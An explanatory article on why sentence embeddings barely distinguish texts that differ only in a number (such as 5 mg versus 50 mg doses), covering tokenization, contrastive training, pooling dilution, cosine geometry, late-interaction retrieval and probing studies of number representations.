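# Why sentence embeddings are insensitive to numbers, and how explicit number representations try to fix it

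## How a number in a sentence becomes part of a vector

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model computes from a whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a computer can search millions of documents by comparing vectors. Search engines rely on this, as do chatbots that look up passages before answering.

The prescriptions "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" differ only in the number, but one dose is ten times the other. Nearly identical vectors are right for a program that sorts notes by topic, but a program that looks for patients on more than 20 mg, or matches a new prescription to an old one, needs the dose to change the vector enough to affect which text ranks first. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two sentences that differ only in the blood pressure reading, where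 120/80 mmHg is normal and 180/110 is dangerous.

### From text to token vectors

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Take 50 mg daily" might become "Take", "50", "mg" and "daily". Longer numbers tend to be split into several tokens. For example, "3035" may become "30" and "35", and Deng and colleagues describe how the comma in "1,100" acts as a boundary, so the number becomes "1", "," and "100".

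The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. The table has separate entries for "5" and "50", just as it does for "cat" and "Tuesday", and no built-in rule that one number is ten times the other. Any relation between the two numbers' vectors comes from training. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) observes that most language models treat numbers like any other token. *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems* (Almasian, Bruseva and Gertz, 2024) makes the same criticism of search engines and adds that one quantity can be written in several ways, such as "6k" and "6,000", which enter the model as different tokens.

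With the older word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, the process nearly ends here. These methods learn which words appear in similar contexts across large text collections, and they assign each word one vector regardless of the sentence around it. The simplest sentence vector is the average of these word vectors. *From Word Vectors to Multimodal Embeddings* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists the loss of word order as a drawback of averaging. Without word order, the sentence vector can lose which number belongs to which unit. "Take 5 mg for 10 days" and "Take 10 mg for 5 days" contain the same words, so they have exactly the same average.

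Newer models use the transformer architecture, which recomputes every token's vector from its surroundings. In each layer, a mechanism called attention forms a weighted sum of vectors from across the text and adds it to the token's own vector. After a dozen or more layers, the vector at "10" reflects whether "mg" or "days" follows it, so the two prescriptions no longer have the same vector.

Which neighbouring tokens contribute to a token's vector depends on the type of model. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) sorts current embedding models into two classes. Encoder-based models, such as E5 and BGE, descend from BERT, in which every token draws on the tokens to its left and right. Decoder-based models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, start from a large language model that generates text from left to right. In a left-to-right model, a token's vector cannot contain information from later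 tokens, as Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*. If 5 is changed to 50, the vector at "Take" stays the same, and only the vectors from the number onwards can change. Springer and colleagues addressed this by feeding in the text twice and using the vectors of the second copy, whose early tokens can draw on the whole first copy. On MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, this raised scores by more than 9% without further training and by about 0.7% with it.

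### Pooling into one vector

A text of ten tokens now has ten vectors, and a sentence embedding has to be one. The step that reduces many to one is pooling. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write the common variants as a single weighted sum over the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i$$

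Mean pooling sets every weight to 1/n. First-token pooling puts all the weight on a special marker that BERT-type models place before the text. Last-token pooling puts it all on the final token. Left-to-right models usually use last-token pooling because only their final position can draw on the whole text. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) uses it with an end-of-text marker as the final token, and reports that it worked better than mean pooling in a recommendation system. Some models, such as NV-Embed, pool with a small trained network.

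Mean pooling averages the vectors of all n tokens, so the number's own vector contributes 1/n of the sentence embedding. Other pooling methods take the vector of a single token, either a special marker or the final token, so the number affects the embedding only through what attention has carried to that token.

Averaging may not account for all the information an embedding loses. An average keeps the centre of a text's token vectors and discards their spread, so two texts with quite different token vectors can end up with nearly the same embedding. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured this collapse on a scale from 0 to 1 for 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. Plain BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, an embedding model made from BERT, averaged 0.018. Most of the other embedding models they tried also improved on the model they started from, though all-MiniLM-L12-v2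 got worse. They attribute the improvement to the token vectors of a text already being close together before pooling in the trained models, which leaves little for averaging to discard.

This is encouraging for embeddings in general, but it does not resolve the dose problem. The Wikipedia pairs were random, so most were about different things, and the measure does not test two sentences that differ in one token. If anything, the crowding suggests that by the last layer the vector at "50" is already similar to its neighbours. If so, a better pooling method could recover little.

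### Comparing two vectors

To compare two embeddings u and v, most systems take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six widely used models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs that scored about 0.8 with one model had an average human rating of 0.763, while pairs that scored about 0.8 with another averaged 0.189. E5-base gave 82.6% of the test pairs a cosine of 0.8 or more, but people rated only 24.5% of them that similar. Yet all six models ranked the pairs in roughly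 the same order as people did. A cosine of 0.97 between a "5 mg" sentence and a "50 mg" sentence is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It is more informative to check whether the same model scores "Take 5 mg daily" higher with "Take five milligrams every day" than with "Take 50 mg daily".

Cosine similarity also stays high when a small edit that doesn't involve numbers greatly changes a sentence's meaning. The embedding developer Jina AI reports a cosine of 0.9884 from its own model between a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam and a flight from Amsterdam to Berlin. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding and its negation score 0.98.

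### Training on pairs

The vectors inside a language model work poorly for comparing sentences until further training adapts them. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) measured this in *Sentence-BERT* on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and scored how well this ranking matched the human one, with 100 as perfect agreement. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8, and BERT's first-token vector scored 29.2. Averaged GloVe vectors, an older and cruder method, scored 61.3. After training on labelled sentence pairs, the same BERT model scored 74.9.

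The standard form of such training today is contrastive. Each example has an anchor text x, such as a question, a matching text $y^+$, and some non-matching texts $y_i^-$. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, given in Zhang and colleagues' survey of pretrained models:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(x,\,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here s is the similarity, usually the cosine, and the temperature τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. The loss falls when the anchor moves closer to its match and away from the rest. The loss has no term for the value of a number, so 5 mg and 50 mg end up apart only if some training example increased the loss when they were close.

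Most training examples don't contrast texts that differ only in a number. They pair an anchor with a matching text, such as a web page title with its body or a forum question with its answer. The non-matching texts, called negatives, are often the matches of other anchors in the same batch, which can be large. E5 used batches of 32,768 pairs. Most of these negatives concern a different subject from the anchor, and they would rarely include a copy of it with only a dose changed. Developers can also write negatives that are meant to be difficult. Jina AI trained two models further on about 11,000 examples of negation and changed word order. To help evaluate the result, the company generated 1,000 test triplets. In one, the anchor is "The river flows from the mountains to the sea" and the negative is the same sentence with "mountains" and "sea" swapped.

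### Keeping one vector per token

Pooling is optional. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, proposed a search method that keeps a vector for every token and puts off the comparison until search time, which they called late interaction. The model encodes query and document separately, so it can store the document's vectors in advance. Each query token then finds its best match among the document's tokens, and the score, known as MaxSim, is the sum of those best matches:

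$$S(q, d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

All vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine.

This looks promising for numbers, because "500" in a query keeps its own vector. But in the query "SSDs with capacity over 500 GB", that vector supplies only one term of the sum, and *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) notes that strong matches on the other words easily outweigh it. The formula also looks for the most similar token, while "over 500" calls for a larger number, so the encoder must already have put any sense of "over" into the token vectors. A smaller problem is that ColBERT saves space by discarding the vectors for a document's punctuation, including decimal points. The difference between "0.5 mg" and "5 mg" then depends on the leading zero and on whatever information attention has passed to the neighbouring tokens.

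In *UIBK-Embedding*, Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026) trained a single-vector model and a late-interaction model from the same starting model on the same data, then compared them on 13 search datasets. The single-vector model did better when a long query had to match as a whole, as in finding counterarguments, while the late-interaction model did better when the match depended on one name or phrase. Matching a dose is closer to the second case, so late interaction may handle it better, but these datasets do not test numbers separately.

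### Scoring a search

Three scores appear repeatedly in the evidence. Recall@10 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten results. For each query, MRR@10 is one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or zero if the first ten contain none, and these values are averaged over all queries. nDCG@10 adds up credit for each relevant result in the first ten, with less credit for results further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ordering.

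Retrieval metrics differ in how much they penalize confusing one number with another. Suppose a query asks for the 5 mg prescription, which is the only relevant document, and the system ranks the 50 mg prescription first and the right one second. Recall@10 is a perfect 1, while MRR@10 is 0.5 and nDCG@10 is about 0.63. A system can confuse doses constantly and still have excellent Recall@10, as long as it ranks the right document in the top ten.

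### Three questions about a number

Whether an embedding "captures" numbers can mean at least three things.

To test whether a number's value can be recovered from a vector, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the number from the vector alone. Wallace and colleagues probed the vectors of single tokens and found, for example, that GloVe and word2vec encode magnitude accurately up to 1,000.

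To test whether a number affects similarity, an experimenter changes only the number in a sentence and measures the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The similarity can stay high even when a probe can recover the number from each embedding. Suppose a made-up embedding of a prescription has two coordinates. The first represents everything except the dose and always equals 10, and the second is the dose in milligrams divided by 50. The 5 mg text becomes (10, 0.1) and the 50 mg text becomes (10, 1). A probe can recover the dose exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 50, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.996. The same thing can happen in real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so changing the dose may have little effect on the results of a search that uses cosine similarity.

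Fujimaki and Kato define a numerical condition as a value, a comparison (equal to, less than or greater than) and, where there is one, a unit. The SSD query above becomes (500, >, GB). A drive of 1 TB satisfies it after conversion, one of 256 GB fails, and a transfer speed of 600 Mbps is not comparable. To respect such a condition, a similarity score must do more than change with the number. If similarity to "over 15%" simply fell with distance from 15, 14% would score higher than 40%, even though only 40% meets the condition.

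Deng and colleagues test the third question directly. They pair "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers, a 20% stake and a 5% stake, and count the model as correct if the first has the higher cosine similarity to the question. A model that always ranked the larger number higher would get this item right without using the 15. They therefore balance questions that ask for values above a threshold with questions that ask for values below one, so such a model would score 50% on the full set, the same as guessing.

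If a model passes this test, its vectors must contain some information about the value, and that information must affect its similarity scores. Failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may lack the value, or may encode it in a form that barely affects the cosine or has no connection to the word "over".

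## Why training and geometry push numbers out of the vector

Researchers have proposed four reasons why "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" get nearly identical vectors. Tokenizers split numbers arbitrarily. Different numbers occur in the same contexts, so a model that learns from context gives them similar vectors. Contrastive training rewards a match in topic and rarely penalises a wrong number. Pooling dilutes the contribution of any single token. All four causes may operate at once, but each would produce a different pattern of failures. A query such as "over 15" poses a further problem, because a number can be greater than 15 without being similar to it.

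### Arbitrary splitting

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging pieces of text that often occur together, so a long number stays whole only if it is common. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of 12345, which may be one token while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". *Dense Retrieval with Quantity Comparison Intent* (Agrawal, K M and colleagues, 2025) shows "256" split into "25" and "6". The "25" then stands for 250, which the model has to infer from the "6" after it.

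Token splitting seems to explain only part of the insensitivity to numbers. Deng and colleagues tested whether models place a question closer to the answer that meets its condition. Averaged over 13 models, accuracy fell from 55.9% for one-digit numbers to 50.0%, the level of guessing, for four-digit numbers, which tokenizers split more often. But writing the numbers out as words, which should help a lot if splitting is the main cause, improved most models only slightly, and accuracy stayed low. Splitting also doesn't explain why models averaged 62% on numbers like 0.8 and 51.5% on numbers like 8.3, since tokenizers typically break both at the decimal point. Accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose, and 0.8 has one significant digit while 8.3 has two. The dose example also needs another explanation, because "5" and "50" are usually single tokens.

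### Shared contexts

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. If the hidden word in a prescription comes between "Take" and "mg daily", 5 and 50 are both good guesses. The model has to give both a high probability, and an easy way to do that is to represent 5 and 50 with similar vectors.

Context does carry some information about size. Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Numeral Embedding*, contrast "Jeff is 190, so he should wear size XXL", where 190 is a height, with "Jeff is 10, so he should wear size XS", where 10 is an age. Numbers of very different sizes tend to be used differently, so learning from context should give 10 and 1995 distinct vectors but 10 and 11 similar ones.

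Jiang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in older word vectors. They trained a version of word2vec on Wikipedia, treating numbers as ordinary words, and tested the 2,342 most frequent numbers. The nearest neighbour on the number line had a closer vector than the second-nearest for 51% of them, about what guessing would give. It had a closer vector than the furthest number in the set for 96% of them. A tenfold dose error, such as 50 for 5, falls somewhere between these two tests. Both numbers are common as doses, ages and prices, so their contexts overlap more than those of 10 and 1995.

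Ni notes that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate training text, while long numbers are rare. But scarcity may not explain the insensitivity to numbers, because Deng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers over infrequent ones. This evidence is weak, since they estimated frequency indirectly, from the length of each number's vector in the model's lookup table. It does fit the shared-context account, in which more examples of "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" would mostly teach the model that the two numbers are interchangeable.

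### Training that rewards topic

Contrastive training asks a model to tell a sentence's match from unrelated sentences. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, worked out which words help with that. A word w is useful if sentences containing it have a different vocabulary from sentences in general, which they measure by its information gain:

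$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} P(w' \mid w)\,\log\frac{P(w' \mid w)}{P(w')}$$

Here P(w′ | w) is the frequency of the word w′ in sentences that contain w, and P(w′) is its overall frequency. "Guitar" has a high information gain because it narrows down the topic, while "the" has a low one because it appears in sentences about everything.

One theory predicts that contrastive training gives more weight to words with high information gain. To test it, researchers measured how much each word contributed to the sentence embedding in nine trained encoders and in the three language models those encoders started from. In BERT with first-token pooling, information gain explained none of the variation in word weights before contrastive training and 32% after training with SimCSE. For MPNet, the figure rose from 0.6% to 21.6%. BERT with mean pooling was an exception. Its figure fell from 24.4% to 22.9%,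 although after training the weights rose about twice as steeply with information gain.

Kurita and colleagues did not test numbers separately, but their work fairly directly implies that training should give most numbers little weight. "Mg" suggests medicine, while "50" can appear in a sentence about almost anything. A number tied to one subject, such as 747, should get more weight. Information gain also tends to be higher for rare words, so a rare number might get considerable weight if it stayed whole, but tokenizers usually split such numbers into common pieces.

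Contrastive training also seems to make models less sensitive to word order, which topic matching can do without. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) shuffled the words of one sentence in each of many pairs and measured the divergence between the distributions of cosine similarities with and without shuffling. After contrastive training, this divergence fell from 0.766 to 0.258 for MiniLM and from 0.819 to 0.302 for MPNet. A model that is less sensitive to word order is more likely to confuse "Take 5 mg for 10 days" with "Take 10 mg for 5 days".

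The resulting errors resemble a failure reported in *Dense X Retrieval* (2023), in which the search model's top passage for a question about Super Bowl 50 was about Super Bowl 5. The topic was right, and few training examples would have penalized the mistake. Deng and colleagues also attribute the problem mostly to training that compares whole sentences or paragraphs. If they are right, adding examples in which a wrong number is the only reason two texts don't match should help, even with the same tokenizer and pooling.

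### Dilution by pooling

A toy calculation shows how little one token can affect an average. Suppose a text has 12 tokens, each with a vector of length 1, and we replace the number's vector a with a different vector b. Dividing by 12 doesn't affect the angle, so the cosine between the two averages equals the cosine between s + a and s + b, where s is the sum of the other 11 vectors.

Suppose first that all the vectors, including a and b, are at right angles to each other. The dot product of the two sums is then 11, because only the shared tokens contribute, and each sum has a squared length of 12. The cosine is 11/12, or about 0.92.

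Now suppose that every pair of vectors, again including a and b, has a cosine of 0.5. Each sum has a squared length of 12 + 132 × 0.5 = 78. The dot product is 66 from the shared tokens, 5.5 each from s with a and s with b, and 0.5 from a with b, which makes 77.5. The cosine is 77.5/78, or about 0.994. For n tokens and a pairwise cosine of c, the general result is

$$\cos = 1 - \frac{1-c}{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,c\bigr)}$$

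Doubling the text to 24 tokens raises the cosine to 0.958 when the vectors are at right angles and to 0.998 when they are crowded.

The crowded case is probably closer to real embedding models, because Hara and colleagues found that the token vectors within a text lie close together after contrastive training. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) reports that mean-pooled embeddings also varied very little from text to text, and attributes this to the many tokens that texts share. For example, two prescriptions that differ only in the dose share all but one token.

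Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general result about averages that gives the same length for the crowded vector. If k unit vectors have an average cosine distance of C (one minus the cosine, averaged over all pairs), the squared length of their mean is

$$\|\mu\|^2 = 1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C$$

With k = 12 and C = 0.5, the squared length of the mean is 78/144, so its length is 0.74. This is also the average cosine between the pooled vector and its parts. When the parts are at right angles, that average is only 0.29, which is why Gao and colleagues find more dilution in texts with diverse parts. The pattern reverses when a token is replaced. If the tokens' vectors are similar, their average is closer to each of them but changes less when one is replaced. An embedding can therefore summarize "Take 50 mg daily" faithfully and still be hard to tell apart from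 the embedding of "Take 5 mg daily".

The other causes make dilution worse. When the two numbers' vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the sentences is 0.917. If shared contexts have given the number vectors a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the sentence cosine rises to 0.992. If the number vectors are still at right angles but training has halved their length, it rises to 0.978.

The toy example leaves out attention, which spreads the change to other tokens. If the new dose also turns each of the other 11 vectors to a cosine of 0.95 with its old version, while all other pairs stay at right angles, the overall cosine falls from 0.917 to 0.871. Attention can also raise the cosine by mixing so much of the surrounding sentence into "5" and "50" that their vectors become more alike. First-token and last-token pooling do not average over the text at the end, but Gao and colleagues argue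 that attention itself computes something close to a weighted average, so a similar analysis applies.

If the other words dilute the number, it should matter less as the text gets longer. The long grant-funding sentence from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* is consistent with this. Its cosine with its own negation is 0.98, higher than the 0.96 with a version that adds only the harmless words "very well". Deng and colleagues also found that models generally did better when most of the words around the number were removed.

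But a high cosine alone doesn't produce a wrong ranking. In Deng and colleagues' test, the two answers differ only in the number, so dilution shrinks the gap between their scores without changing which is higher. A model with a weak but correct signal would still rank the correct answer higher. Accuracy near 50% means that the wrong answer often scores higher, which dilution alone can't explain. In an ordinary search, where documents also differ in wording, the small gap becomes a problem because almost any other difference can outweigh it.

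### Why "over 15" is not a similarity

Even if training gave close numbers close vectors, a query for 15 would score 10 and 20 alike, so those scores could not be used to find numbers over 15.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, while "greater than" is not: 20 is greater than 15, but 15 isn't greater than 20. A model can get around this because the query contains the word "over" and can therefore have a different vector from the number alone. Suppose number vectors lie on a quarter circle, from small numbers at 0° to large ones at 90°, with 10 at 30°, 15 at 45° and 20 at 60°. The following made-up query directions would give the right order:

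| Query | Direction of query vector | Cosine with 10 | Cosine with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15" | 45° | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "over 15" | 90° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| "under 15" | 0° | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The geometry therefore allows inequalities. The circle gives the vectors a size axis, and "over" points the query towards its large end. But "under" has to reverse that direction, which is hard because the two queries differ by only one short word. "Over" and "under" also occur in similar contexts and carry little information about the topic, so the pressures that make 5 and 50 hard to tell apart probably affect these words too.

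Even in the correct arrangement, "over 15" and "over 500" both point to 90°, so the query no longer encodes the threshold. Documents that differ only in the number are still ranked correctly, because every number above the threshold scores higher than every number below it. But when the subject also varies, a document with 1,000 on a slightly wrong subject can outrank one with 16 on the right subject for the query "over 15". To prevent this, the score would have to rise sharply at the query's threshold, here between 14 and 16, and then level off.

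Deng and colleagues found much higher accuracy on "greater than" questions than on "less than" questions. They don't explain the difference, but one would expect it if many models had a weak size axis and often failed to reverse it for "under".

Some queries don't state the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues note that a 12-hour battery will satisfy someone looking for a "phone with 10 hour battery", but a "2-way" switch must have exactly two ways. Their search system predicts which comparison the user intends and replaces the single similarity score with separate small networks for less than, equal to and greater than.

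### The granularity dilemma

One way to counter dilution is to make the number's vector longer. If the number's vector has length 3 in the earlier example of 12 tokens at right angles, changing the number lowers the cosine to 11/20, or 0.55. But two texts that share only the number then have a cosine of 9/20, or 0.45, up from 0.08. The two cosines always add up to 1 in this example, so making the embedding more sensitive to the number makes it equally less sensitive to the topic.

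Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, observed a similar trade-off in real models and named it the granularity dilemma. They collected 3,024 short image captions and 404 brief queries, mostly for objects or events, and labelled the relevance of every caption to every query. Existing embedding models made many mistakes on these seemingly easy queries, such as returning purple butterflies for "purple flower". The best model, with 7 billion parameters, scored an nDCG@10 of 86.6 out of 100, while people scored 97.8 on a sample of the queries.

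They then trained a small model, BGE, further on queries written by a language model. Some queries were summaries or long questions about a passage, and others were keywords and short phrases for its details. The passages were either web texts or other image captions. The researchers tested each version on their own captions and on two existing collections, of product titles and video titles:

| Further training | Captions | Products | Videos |
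|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 |
| Summaries of web texts | 84.7 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Keywords from web texts | 87.2 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Summaries of captions | 84.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Keywords from captions | 88.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Both, from captions | 91.8 | 60.2 | 65.2 |

Keywords helped more than summaries on captions and hurt more on products and videos. Subject matter can't explain this difference, because it holds when both come from the same passages. But gains on captions don't always come with large losses elsewhere. Summaries of web texts raised the caption score by almost 6 points and lowered the score on each of the other collections by little more than 1 point.

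One of the errors on videos involves a number. For the query "Alone Season 2 Chinese Edition", the keyword-trained model gave too much weight to "Season 2" or "Chinese" and too little to *Alone*, the name of the programme. Xu and colleagues suggest that keyword training teaches a model which details are present but not their relative importance. A match on "Season 2" matters only if the programme is also right, and the same is true of a dose such as 50 mg and its drug.

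Their experiments don't isolate numbers, so they don't show how much worse general search would get if a model were more sensitive to doses. They do suggest that anyone who trains a model on numbers should also test it on general search.

### Outvoting in late interaction

Xu and colleagues tested only single-vector models. Late-interaction models don't pool token vectors, so a long document no longer dilutes the number's effect, but a long query still does. In the query "SSDs with capacity over 500 GB", the number supplies one of six MaxSim terms if each word is one token.

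Suppose the right document scores 0.9 on the number's term and the wrong document scores 0.7. If the right document is worded a little differently, so that it scores 0.05 lower than the wrong one on each of the other five terms, it gains 0.2 on the number but loses 0.25 on the other words, and the wrong document ranks first.

The gap on the number's own term may be even smaller, since "2,000" and "20,000" can have nearly indistinguishable token vectors, as Fujimaki and Kato point out. MaxSim can also match "500" and "GB" in different places, so a drive with 256 GB of storage and a speed of 500 MB/s could score well on both. Attention reduces this risk if the vector at "500" reflects the unit that follows it.

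Numbers being outweighed by other words and numbers having poor vectors are separate problems that need different remedies. Enlarging the number's term is enough to fix the first. When Fujimaki and Kato removed the part of their model that does this, nDCG@10 fell from 0.592 to 0.545, so the number's weight matters. But a larger term helps only if the right number already scores higher than the wrong one.

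## Probes: can the value be read back from the vector?

Probes are the usual way to tell whether a sentence vector contains no trace of the dose or contains it but with little effect on the cosine. If the dose is missing, no other way of comparing vectors will recover it, but if it is there, a different comparison or further training might.

### How a probe works

To probe an embedding model for doses, a researcher embeds many sentences with known doses, leaves the model unchanged and trains the probe on the resulting vectors. The simplest kind of probe is linear:

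$$\hat{y} = w \cdot v + b$$

Here v is the sentence vector, and training finds the weights w and constant b that bring the predictions ŷ closest to the true doses. The test uses numbers outside the training set. Otherwise the probe could memorise which vector belongs to 50, even if no pattern connected the vectors of 49, 50 and 51.

As a control, Wallace and colleagues assigned random vectors to the integers from 0 to 999. Their probe had a typical error of 293 on these vectors, about the same as guessing 500 every time. If a probe does much better than that on a model's vectors, those vectors contain information about the value.

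The information need not come from training, though. Wallace and colleagues also tested a network that reads a number character by character, with random, untrained weights. Given five numbers of similar size from the same range, a probe on its vectors picked the largest 87% of the time, against 78% for GloVe. A number's digits determine its value, so a vector that roughly preserves the spelling is enough for the probe.

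A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still predict the tense of new sentences from the simplest encoder's vectors with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell from 84% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Information about a dose could likewise remain in a sentence embedding from pretraining but have little effect on similarity.

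A low score from a linear probe is ambiguous too, because the vector may lack the information or encode it in a nonlinear pattern that the probe can't find. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often assume the information is absent. A more flexible probe can find nonlinear patterns, but it may also pick up features that the model never uses.

### Two early studies of word vectors

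Two 2019 studies tested whether word vectors capture numbers, with seemingly opposite results. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, in *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, called the vectors inadequate for dealing precisely with numbers. Wallace and colleagues found "a surprising degree of numeracy" in them.

Naik and colleagues mostly did without a trained probe. They compared number vectors by cosine similarity, using 2,260 numbers and 11 ready-made sets of word vectors from the GloVe, FastText and word2vec families. Each test asked whether a number's vector was closer to that of its neighbour on the number line than to some other number's:

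| The vector of 3 must be closer to 4 than to | Random vectors | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| every other number | 0.04% | 3% to 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% to 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 49% | 82% to 96% |

They concluded that the vectors capture size approximately and suspected that this information comes from context, much as Jiang and colleagues argued. Vectors trained on 56 million sentences that all contained numbers did no better than vectors trained on the same number of sentences chosen without that requirement.

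The same study also tested what it calls numeration, the link between "3" and "three", and the vectors did much worse. The number word closest to a digit was the matching one less than 2% of the time, and "3" was closer to "three" than to "four" in 48% to 59% of comparisons of this kind. Even when the alternative was a remote word such as "billion", only GloVe vectors did well, though one GloVe set scored 10%. The gap between formats persists in newer models. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found digits and number words in separate regions of the vector space, although the numbers were arranged similarly within each region. This separation could make it harder to match "5 mg" with "five milligrams".

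Wallace and colleagues trained probes on three tasks. One was to find the largest of five numbers of similar size, where guessing gives 20%. The others were to decode a number's value from its vector and to add two numbers given only their vectors. In each range they used 80% of the integers for training and the rest for testing. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which weight large misses heavily:

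| Vectors | Largest of five, 0–999 | Largest of five, 0–9,999 | Decoding error, 0–99 | Decoding error, 0–999 | Decoding error, 0–9,999 | Addition error, 0–999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 21% | 29.9 | 293 | 2,883 | 410 |
| word2vec | 78% | 71% | 2.3 | 18.8 | 333 | 21.2 |
| GloVe | 78% | 72% | 2.2 | 13.8 | 174 | 16.5 |
| ELMo | 88% | 76% | 2.4 | 13.5 | 62 | 15.5 |
| BERT | 62% | 52% | 3.2 | 29.0 | 432 | 67.8 |

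ELMo, an earlier language model than BERT, builds each word's vector from its characters. BERT did worst of the pretrained models on large numbers, and Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because its tokenizer splits numbers arbitrarily. The decoding errors in the table are for a probe that is a small neural network. With a linear probe instead, the error on the range 0 to 999 rose from 13.8 to 23.3 for GloVe and from 29.0 to 64.4 for BERT.

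The probes mostly failed outside their training range. Probes trained on numbers from 0 to 150 had to find the largest of five numbers between 151 and 160. Accuracy was 19% with GloVe, 35% with BERT and 65% with ELMo. In a decoding test with training numbers from −500 to 500, the BERT probe predicted values near the top of that range for most larger numbers, while the word2vec probe's predictions fell as the true numbers rose. A probe can therefore fit numbers throughout its training range without learning a rule that holds for all numbers. A probe tested only on doses up to 100 mg gives little assurance about 500 mg.

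Wallace and colleagues had become interested in word vectors because of NAQANet, a question-answering model that used GloVe vectors together with a character-level network. They tested it on DROP, a set of paragraphs with questions that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer, was 49 out of 100 overall but 89 on questions about which of two things is larger. The 89 slightly overstates the model's ability, because guessing between two options is right half the time. The model scored 68 on questions about the longest or largest item, which are harder to guess, but that score dropped to 32 when they multiplied the numbers in the paragraphs by random factors between 11 and 100.

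The groups reached opposite verdicts largely because they required different things. A typical error of 14 on a scale of 0 to 999 is easily small enough to show that a vector encodes magnitude, but far too large if the vector of 3 has to be closer to 4 than to 5. Naik and colleagues' own data contain both results. They also predicted each number's value from the values of its nearest neighbours in the vector space, and one GloVe set gave an R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same set put the right neighbour closest only 11% of the time.

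Wallace and colleagues also point out that their neural probes can combine a vector's coordinates in complicated ways, whereas cosine similarity, which Naik and colleagues' test uses, compares the vectors as they are. A search engine that ranks by cosine similarity has the same limitation as that test, because it has no probe to pick out the part of the vector that holds the number.

### Waves inside large language models

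*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found much more exact number information in large language models than earlier work had. It examined the lookup tables of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Linear probes had given poor results on such models, but a probe designed to detect wave patterns recovered the exact integer almost every time in most of them. The same probe scored zero on random vectors and on a shuffled lookup table.

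Waves can store a number much as clock hands show the time. A hand that goes round once every 10 numbers gives the last digit, and one that goes round once every 1,000 numbers gives the approximate size. The sine and cosine of each hand's angle supply two coordinates, and a few hands with different speeds are enough to identify the number exactly.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, asked how similar these patterns are across models and whether they last beyond the lookup table. They broke the number vectors of eight models down into waves and found that the models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. They then designed a probe that gives every candidate number n a score,

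$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_k a_k \sin(f_k n + \phi_k)\,(W x)_k$$

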